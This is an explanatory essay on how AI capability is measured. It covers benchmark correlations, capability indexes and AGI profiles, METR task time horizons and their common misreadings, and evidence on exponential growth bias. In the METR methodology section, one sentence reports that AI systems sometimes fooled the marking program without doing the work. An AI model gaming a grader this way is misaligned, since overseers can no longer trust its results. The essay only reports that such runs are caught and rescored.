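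But leaked test questions can't explain the strongest AI results of 2026. The perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad were on newly written problems, and no model could have memorized a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, because none existed yet.

### The evidence for one number

The best argument for a single score is that models that are better at one thing are usually better at others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two tests of coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Someone who knows only that one model beats another at mathematics can therefore make a good guess about which is better at coding.

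Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain such correlations. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied it to 29 early models and 27 tasks. The average correlation was 0.56, and they concluded that abilities were "not monolithic". Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, text prediction and reasoning, explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the differences in scores. The fit was poor, as expected with so few models.

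One of their results is relevant to OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, and the reasoning and text-prediction factors had a correlation of only 0.22. With 29 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.5. Still, a regulator who relied on perplexity would have to decide at what stage of training to measure it.

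Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data and found much stronger support for using a single score. They used 591 models and 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% typically in people. So a single score summarized the differences between these models better than IQ summarizes the differences between people.

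The choice of tests may partly explain why the models' scores correlate so strongly. All 12 tests used text, and none measured spatial ability. But people's scores on the verbal parts of the Wechsler test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow range of tests can't fully explain the result. The models also answered hundreds or thousands of questions on some tests, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than is usual in people. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or mainly achievement, as it might in a well-taught student.

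The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this pattern into a score. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. The expected result of a model on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch AI's example, the ARC-AGI puzzles have a difficulty of about 145 and a slope (α) of 0.21, so a model with an index of 140 should get about 25% and one with 150 about 72%. The method estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, shows that such a scale can also be used to detect when progress speeds up, which no single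 benchmark can do for long because models soon reach its maximum score.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest dimension in the index's data explains about half the variance. The next largest is barely distinguishable from noise, but a colleague of the author recognized it as "Claude" because Anthropic's models were at one end of it. Those models were good at long tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. They dated from 2024 and 2025, so this particular pattern may not have lasted.

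All these correlations are probably too high as a guide to choosing between current models. In a school for ages 5 to 15, pupils with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, which raises the correlation between scores on any two benchmarks that tested both models. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. Among models released within a few months of each other, a lead in one area is weaker evidence of a lead in another.

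The scores may rise together because models have a single underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or because developers work on many unrelated abilities at once to meet customer demand. Similarly, rich countries tend to have both better hospitals and better railways, even though building a railway doesn't improve medical care. In its analysis, Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that is right, a general score will summarize a model's abilities well as long as developers keep funding improvements in every area, but may not when a developer concentrates on a single ability.

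### Why a general factor is not an IQ

A factor that explains how models differ from one another doesn't show how any of them compares with people. Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These values aren't based on human scores, though they look like IQs, and one person in 2,300 has an IQ above 150. Setting them at 1,300 and 1,500 would have produced the same predictions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the size of a point on the index depends on modeling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so a ten-point gain doesn't necessarily mean the same thing at both ends of the scale.

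Researchers could add people to the index by giving them the same benchmarks, but they would first have to decide which people to test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend heavily on the benchmark and on the human sample, which is often small and chosen for convenience. A single scale also requires that the same tasks be hard for both people and models. Most adults find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, whereas the models of 2024 were much better at the science questions than at the puzzles. No single difficulty rating for each benchmark can fit both groups. Similarly, in vocabulary tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, models did about as well on rare words as on common ones.

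The *ADELE technical blog* explains that factor analysis also misses any ability that all models of one generation have, because that ability accounts for none of the differences between them. The same is true of people, and this explains much of what goes wrong when a machine is given an IQ. Nearly every adult can read a clock, whether they score 90 or 136, so a question about clocks would reveal little about an adult's IQ. When readers hear that GPT-5.5 has an IQ of 136, they assume it has the abilities that nearly everybody has, which the test didn't measure.

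### Uneven abilities

Strong correlations between tests are compatible with Mitchell's view that AI is jagged. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 on one test, and 20, 30 and 40 on another. The correlation is perfect, since the models rank in the same order on both tests, yet all three do far better on the first. Correlations show which models are ahead, but they don't show whether the leader is good at everything.

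Mitchell traces some of the unevenness to systems that get the right answer for the wrong reason. She describes a network that identified malignant skin lesions in photographs with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors often measure the lesions that worry them. A system like that can do well on a benchmark and then fail when a malignant lesion is photographed without a ruler. Mitchell also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

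Some of the unevenness comes from how people choose tests. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, excludes any question that a leading model answered correctly when the test was being made. Early scores were therefore guaranteed to be low, and University of Sydney (2026) reports that GPT-4o got 2.7%. Such a test is useful for measuring later progress, but the first results exaggerate how weak models are in the subject. Lists of weaknesses also go out of date quickly, as the picture puzzles show. A more recent list is ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which catalogs how two leading models of spring 2026 went wrong on a set of unfamiliar games that test whether a system can explore, plan and adapt.

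Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt at a full profile in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Like recent editions of the Wechsler test, their profile draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points.

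| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The table is much more informative than the totals. A third of the improvement came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. GPT-5 got the maximum score in mathematics and writing, but couldn't retain what it learned from one day to the next. Developers partly make up for this by giving a model long documents to consult while it works. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and warn that they hide the underlying weakness. This is a reasonable concern about usefulness over weeks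 or months. But the weakness is less reassuring about danger, because a system that finishes a harmful task using a workaround does as much harm as one with the real ability.

The total depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, writing and mathematics each counted double, but 50% if the three kinds of memory did. The paper describes equal weights as one reasonable choice among many and acknowledges that the total "could be misleading". A system could score 90% despite being badly impaired by having no long-term memory. The paper therefore recommends publishing the whole profile.

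The profile also hides strengths, because it caps each ability at 10 points. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a system that disproves famous conjectures can't score higher. The cap is sensible in a test of whether AI has caught up with an educated adult, but it limits the profile as a guide to risk, because the profile doesn't show how far a system surpasses people. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some dangerous systems, including ones that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, could arrive before AGI.

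### Claude Mythos Preview

Six months later, Anthropic decided that one of its models was too dangerous to release widely because of a single ability, hacking. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes a general-purpose model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, judged that its hacking had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary", and thought that its other abilities were not similarly worrying, though he couldn't be sure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, called the question of whether Mythos was AGI a red herring, and wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new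 report on Mythos?* that AI doesn't have to be AGI to cause harm.

Independent evidence indicated that the ability was real. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index, using much the same method as for its general index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

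That index mostly measures the ability to write code that exploits a known flaw. An attacker also has to find the flaw, and Epoch AI thought the size of the advance in finding flaws was unclear. At 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked data-transfer software, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, users reported fewer false alarms than with earlier models, probably because a model that can exploit a flaw can also confirm that it exists.

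So even a profile with an entry for hacking could have misled people. A company deciding how quickly to install security updates needs to know that known flaws have become easier to exploit. But to decide whether to pay for another search of its code, it needs to know how much better Mythos is at finding new flaws, and the evidence for that was much weaker.

Rising general scores were a reason to expect better hacking at some stage, since Mythos was a general-purpose model and its hacking improved along with much else. Mowshowitz thought the model was roughly in line with past progress, given its size and the time elapsed. But Anthropic couldn't have used a general score to identify which ability required restrictions, and software companies couldn't have used one to work out what to prepare for.

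### Problems with profiles

Mythos also shows a weakness in profiles based on human psychology. The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* don't include hacking or designing pathogens. Psychologists had no reason to include them, because they developed their tests to compare ordinary people. AI IQ's four categories don't include hacking either. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates the demands of each task on 18 scales with no upper limit. This avoids the ceiling that hides superhuman mathematics, but readers have to interpret 18 numbers and still work out which combinations would be dangerous.

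Longer profiles leave out less, but fewer people will read them to the end. Those who do may still average the entries, or remember only the total if there is one. *A Definition of AGI* makes it easy to remember only the total, because its abstract gives totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, while the advice to report the profile comes near the end of the paper. Gabriel Alfour, who wrote that there is no IQ for AI, is a co-author. A profile meant to inform people about risk would probably work better with no total and only a few entries, such as finding software flaws, exploiting them and helping a novice to make a biological weapon.

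## Task time horizons: how they are measured and misread

Like an IQ score, METR's time horizon is a single number, but it is based on how long people need for a task rather than on how they rank against each other. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's graph of horizons over time with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including calls by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. They offer no opinion data to support this, but the graph does appear in the arguments.

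### How METR measures a horizon

Before November 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the answer as a success or a failure. Understanding AI describes an eight-hour task in which a programmer has to write custom graphics-chip code for software that handles trade executions, without breaking any of the software's functions.

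METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task typically has about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate.

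Each AI system then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the system fooled the marking program without doing the work, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −b × log₂(t / h)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When t equals h, the right side is zero, the odds are even and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b is the amount by which the log odds fall each time task length doubles. METR chooses the h and b that best fit the system's record. The equation does not include the time the AI system itself takes.

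### The same curve at higher success rates

Suppose a system has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the system reaches 80% on tasks 2.3 doublings shorter than 4 hours, or about 48 minutes. The same steps give the other rows.

| Success rate | Odds | Doublings below 4 hours | Task length |
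|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 4 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.3 | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.7 | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7.7 | 70 seconds |

Someone who hears "four hours" but needs work that is right 99 times in 100 should therefore expect it only on tasks that take a person about a minute. The slope matters as much as the horizon. A second system with the same 4-hour horizon and a slope of 1.2 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 1 hour 48 minutes, more than twice the length the first can manage at that rate, yet both would appear at the same height on METR's best-known graph.

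The bottom row was calculated and could not have been measured. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, explained in a January 2026 post for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each length range. Nearly all of them would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

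Even the 80% horizon, which the International AI Safety Report uses, is less reliable than it looks, because METR fits the whole curve with only two parameters. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

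### From five hours to a working week

In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to the graph with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records a first estimate of 14.5 hours for the time horizon of Opus 4.6 and a later one of about 12. The estimate fell because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep slopes. Removing the penalty on March 3, 2026, lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval for the revised figure as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task in the set, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on observed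 successes at that length.

Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, but she found the underlying results hard to dismiss. The set had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, which made her own year-end forecast look too cautious. Still, with so few long tasks, chance can affect the estimate a lot. About 15% of the set is public, and when Barry used only the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public tasks about optimizing machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thought the scores were legitimate.

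In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, to its time-horizon graph at 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Readers could see from the graph that Mythos was at or beyond the limit of what the test could measure, but they could not tell a 20-hour system from a 60-hour one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already explained that much longer tasks were needed because most of the original ones took people 8 hours or less.

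METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

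METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though it noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes the January 2026 revision, which added long tasks, dropped flawed ones and put the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 11, while a doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies it by 100.

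The acceleration may be real but not universal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both subjects, and computers can check the answers, which makes it easy to train systems by rewarding success.

The longest tasks raise a different difficulty, since METR counts only work that people cannot easily split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Cotra points out that several people cannot usefully share an hour of debugging, but teams routinely divide a month of programming and almost always divide a year of it. If month-long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, a system that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep going on projects of any size, with some copies managing others.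 Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Still, because longer projects are easier to divide, the step from a week to a month may be quite unlike the step from an hour to four hours. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by the time a large team would need instead.

### What the horizon does not mean

The most common misreading, and the first in Kwa's January list, is that the horizon is how long an AI system can work by itself. Systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one with a four-hour horizon might take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person four hours. A program without a long horizon can also run unattended for days, whether it achieves nothing or completes thousands of small jobs.

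Many summaries omit the success rate and the subject matter. Faisal's headline, that AI can finish "a Week's Worth of Human Work", gives the length correctly, but a reader could easily conclude that systems finish such work reliably and in any profession. Adding ten words, "about half the time, on software tasks with clear instructions", would supply both details. Kwa noted that some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or higher. The hypothetical system with the 4-hour horizon would reach that rate only on tasks shorter than three minutes.

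Omitting the subject is the more serious of the two. METR applied the same method to other fields and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. At a hundredfold difference, a system with a four-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 2.4 minutes on visual computer use. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes.

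Readers can also easily mistake a doubling of the horizon for a doubling of ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. Suppose the imaginary system's horizon doubles from 4 hours to 8 while its slope stays at 0.6. Its success rate rises from 77% to 86% on one-hour tasks, from 50% to 65% on four-hour tasks, and from 12% to 20% on 40-hour tasks, but it doesn't double at any task length. Kwa warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because a system that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways and need more help each time.

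Understanding AI makes a subtler version of the same leap. GPT-2, from 2019, could do tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, so the article suggests that GPT-5 can handle tasks 5,400 times "harder". The 5,400 figure is a ratio of task lengths. Whether the tasks are also that much harder depends on how difficulty grows with length, which researchers can test.

A system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others, rather than having even odds on each. METR examined GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more generally. Systems got the same result on every attempt at 83% of tasks,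 compared with about 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent. This consistency lets users learn which jobs a system does well, and it is evidence that length leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a machine.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

A time horizon is a sensible measure only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, replaced this with the weaker assumption that longer tasks are not easier. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems.

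Overall, task length predicted difficulty for AI well, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose with length. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph. The new curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the estimates for some of these systems moved outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are almost the same.

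The reanalysis also estimates each system's ability directly, on a scale with no natural unit. Once rescaled, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's graph may therefore be an excellent record of general ability at software tasks, with slightly wrong labels in hours. The choice of unit again determines the shape of the trend, since the horizons rise exponentially while the abilities rise roughly linearly.

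Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons measured in hours have grown exponentially, but they warn that the relation between length and difficulty may not stay the same for tasks longer than a day. There could be another range, between a week and a month, where difficulty barely increases with length. Horizons would then shoot up with little real improvement. If difficulty instead increased steeply over that range, progress would seem to stall.

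Errors in the human times are another possible weakness. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, just as the highest scores in an exam tend to include some luck. He thought correcting for this might reduce the horizons of leading systems by around 30%, but he couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

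In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

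The doubling time is more reliable because a consistent error cancels out. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, a rise from 4 hours to 8 would become a rise from 8 hours to 16, which is still one doubling in the same number of months. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler identified a possible error of this kind that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, its recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and true horizons would be growing faster than the graph shows. Kwa reported a colleague's similar concern that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, and that a consistent bias in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

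METR has much better evidence for how fast AI is improving on software tasks than for the time horizon of any one system. Public discussion tends to focus on the latest system to set a record, whose horizon is measured least reliably. Kwa thought it made little sense to care whether a system was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Messy work and judgment

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear instructions, and produce results that a program can mark. Professionals usually know a project's history and discuss it with colleagues, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, who lacks that context, could do in two hours.

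The original study tried to measure the effect of this tidiness. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that the study scored tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as irreversible mistakes, resources that each attempt uses up, and results that are hard to measure. These features hindered AI systems more than people, but the study found no sign that systems were improving more slowly on the messier tasks. If that still holds, messiness delays systems in reaching a given level but doesn't prevent it. Code can also pass every automatic test and still be unfit to use, and in later work METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

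Human completion times also predict AI success less well outside METR's own task set. OpenAI tested systems on freelance programming jobs with known prices. Price should roughly track the hours a job takes, but it had no correlation with success, and Kwa said he still didn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite other cases in which human time predicted success poorly, including video understanding and a broad range of economically useful tasks.

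The November update tested judgment directly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review explainer, reports that systems had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Systems also scored philosophical arguments, and did this worse than people. According to the explainer, the main open question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work such as choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

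The failed evaluation designs are informative because METR's own job is designing evaluations, so its staff can recognize a good one. But if the same staff would also have rejected most proposals from outside researchers, the result is weaker evidence of a gap between people and machines than the comparison on philosophical arguments is. Epoch AI got a similar result in more ordinary work. It gave real tasks from its own office to six systems, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI ability, and none of the systems met the standard it expects of employees. Hong describes the test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a 2026 article.

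### Success rates inside OpenAI

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with figures on how its own researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of assignments that agents completed without human help in two bands of estimated human effort.

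| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These results allow a rough comparison with METR's measure. A curve of METR's kind through the two October figures, using the middle of each band, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. The March figures give about 50 minutes. By this estimate, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real research tasks doubled about every five months, which is not very far from METR's pace, but it was only around two hours when METR's was approaching a week. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, especially so far outside the bands, but they illustrate how a system can become far more useful on long tasks while remaining about as unreliable as before on short ones.

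*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) centers its critique of METR-style graphs on this contrast. Naam estimates that the best systems of September 2026 would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, but he derives real-world horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's. The METR-scale estimate is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one.

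Naam's argument that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in ordinary research is persuasive, but the multiples are less reliable than they look. He derived the 26.7-hour figure himself by converting scores on Epoch AI's general index into METR's units, at task lengths where METR had called its own measurements unreliable. Every METR task has a solution, while researchers often try things that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in a reply to critics. This difference particularly affects the 80% horizon, because if more than a fifth of the assignments were impossible, even a perfect agent would not have one. OpenAI's measure also counts an assignment as a success only if nobody stepped in, though a researcher might step in after a change of plan.

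The type of work made more difference than its length. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but on only 25% of those to write inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) put this contrast in the headline of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. By comparison, the agents' success rate was 11 percentage points lower in the longer band of effort than in the shorter one. On the October curve, a task would have to become about 40 times longer for the success rate to drop from 79% to 25%. Some of the gap may come from length, if monitoring jobs tend to be shorter. But a manager who knew only how long an assignment would take a person still couldn't judge well whether to give it to an agent.

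### Another single number based on people

The time horizon has several of the faults that critics find in AI IQs. It is a single number that depends on which people were timed and which tasks are in the set. Kwa noted that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired. If METR had timed them instead, every horizon would be shorter even though the AI systems were the same, just as an IQ changes when a publisher picks a different norm group. A horizon for software also leaves out the weakness at visual tasks that a capability profile would show.

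Time horizons use people as a reference differently from IQ scores. An IQ score ranks a system among people, so it becomes meaningless once the system is ahead of all of them. METR uses people only to measure the length of each task, so a horizon implies no ranking. A four-hour horizon doesn't show whether a system is better or worse than a programmer, and METR's own professionals failed some of the tasks. The measure also doesn't depend on the human general factor. The time a programmer needs to fix a fault doesn't become misleading when a system can fix the fault but can't read a clock.

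The horizon can also be tested. A system with a four-hour horizon should complete about ten of twenty new software tasks that take experts four hours, if the tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking. If it completes two, either the estimate was wrong or the tasks were of a different kind. Saying that a model has an IQ of 136 doesn't lead to any prediction this specific about its work. METR also publishes intervals, which have been very wide, and a doubling time, which has held up under several attempts to disprove it. The doubling time is the best single number available for how fast AI is improving at software.

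A fair one-sentence summary would be that GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time on well-specified software tasks that take an expert about a week. Listeners would be unlikely to take this as a claim about nursing or running a company, as they might with "AI can do a week's work", though it still leaves out the confidence interval.

The measure is also limited by what people can do. A task has a length only if a person can complete it or an expert can reasonably estimate how long it would take. AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture after mathematicians had failed to do so for decades, so there is no human completion time for that task. Altman's remark about tasks that would take a person centuries has the same problem, since nobody has timed such a task.

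## Experiments and track records on extrapolating exponential growth

Even a reliable doubling time helps only readers who can work out where repeated doubling leads. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that most people greatly underestimate exponential growth, a tendency they call exponential growth bias. Writers on AI often cite this bias to explain why progress surprises people. Some also argue that people should trust a steep curve over any doubts about it, but the experiments support this argument less well than they support the explanation.

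### Why people guess too low

In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants an air pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive prediction of its level five years later. They counted 25,000 as the correct answer. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, report that in some versions of the experiment 90% of participants gave less than half that figure, and two thirds gave less than a tenth. People who saw the numbers plotted as a curve did no better.

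In 2022, Hanjo Hamann pointed out two flaws in this famous study. The numbers don't follow an exact exponential, and air pollution need not grow exponentially at all. The first flaw matters little. The index grew by an average factor of about 2.65 a year, which would have taken it to roughly 19,000, so an answer below 2,500 is still far too low. The second is more serious, because someone who expected the government to clean up the air could sensibly have given a low answer, and the experimenters would have recorded it as a mistake about growth. Similarly, a skeptic of AI progress may have good reasons to expect growth to slow, and it could be wrong to attribute their skepticism to growth bias.

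Teichman and Zamir reply that the criticism does not undermine the large body of later research on the bias. Some of those experiments avoid the problem by telling participants how fast a quantity grows. When Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked people how they had estimated future economic growth, about a third had multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods. At 7% a year for 30 years, that method gives total growth of 210% instead of the correct 661%.

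Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to help. In one experiment, raising the top reward from $15 to $75 had no effect, and participants who were free to use calculators and spreadsheets still showed the bias. Feedback does help. People who made 100 predictions in a row, each one step ahead, and saw the right answer after each became very accurate. But someone who forecasts AI two years ahead has to wait two years for feedback on that forecast.

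### Growth rates and doubling times

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) tested whether the way a growth rate is expressed affects people's estimates. In late March 2020 they told 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or mathematics, that 974 people in a country had caught an infectious disease. One group learned the daily growth rate and the other the doubling time. Both groups estimated the number of cases after 30 days without a calculator. They also estimated how many infections the country would avoid by slowing the disease from the faster of two rates to the slower one.

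| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given the growth rate | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections avoided by slowing the disease | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

At the faster rate, the disease would reach 15,000 cases in about 12 days and 256,000 in about 24. The typical student's estimate of cases after a month was therefore about 18 days behind the actual spread when the student knew the growth rate, and about 6 days behind when the student knew the doubling time. METR already reports its trend as a doubling time, which is the better choice on this evidence.

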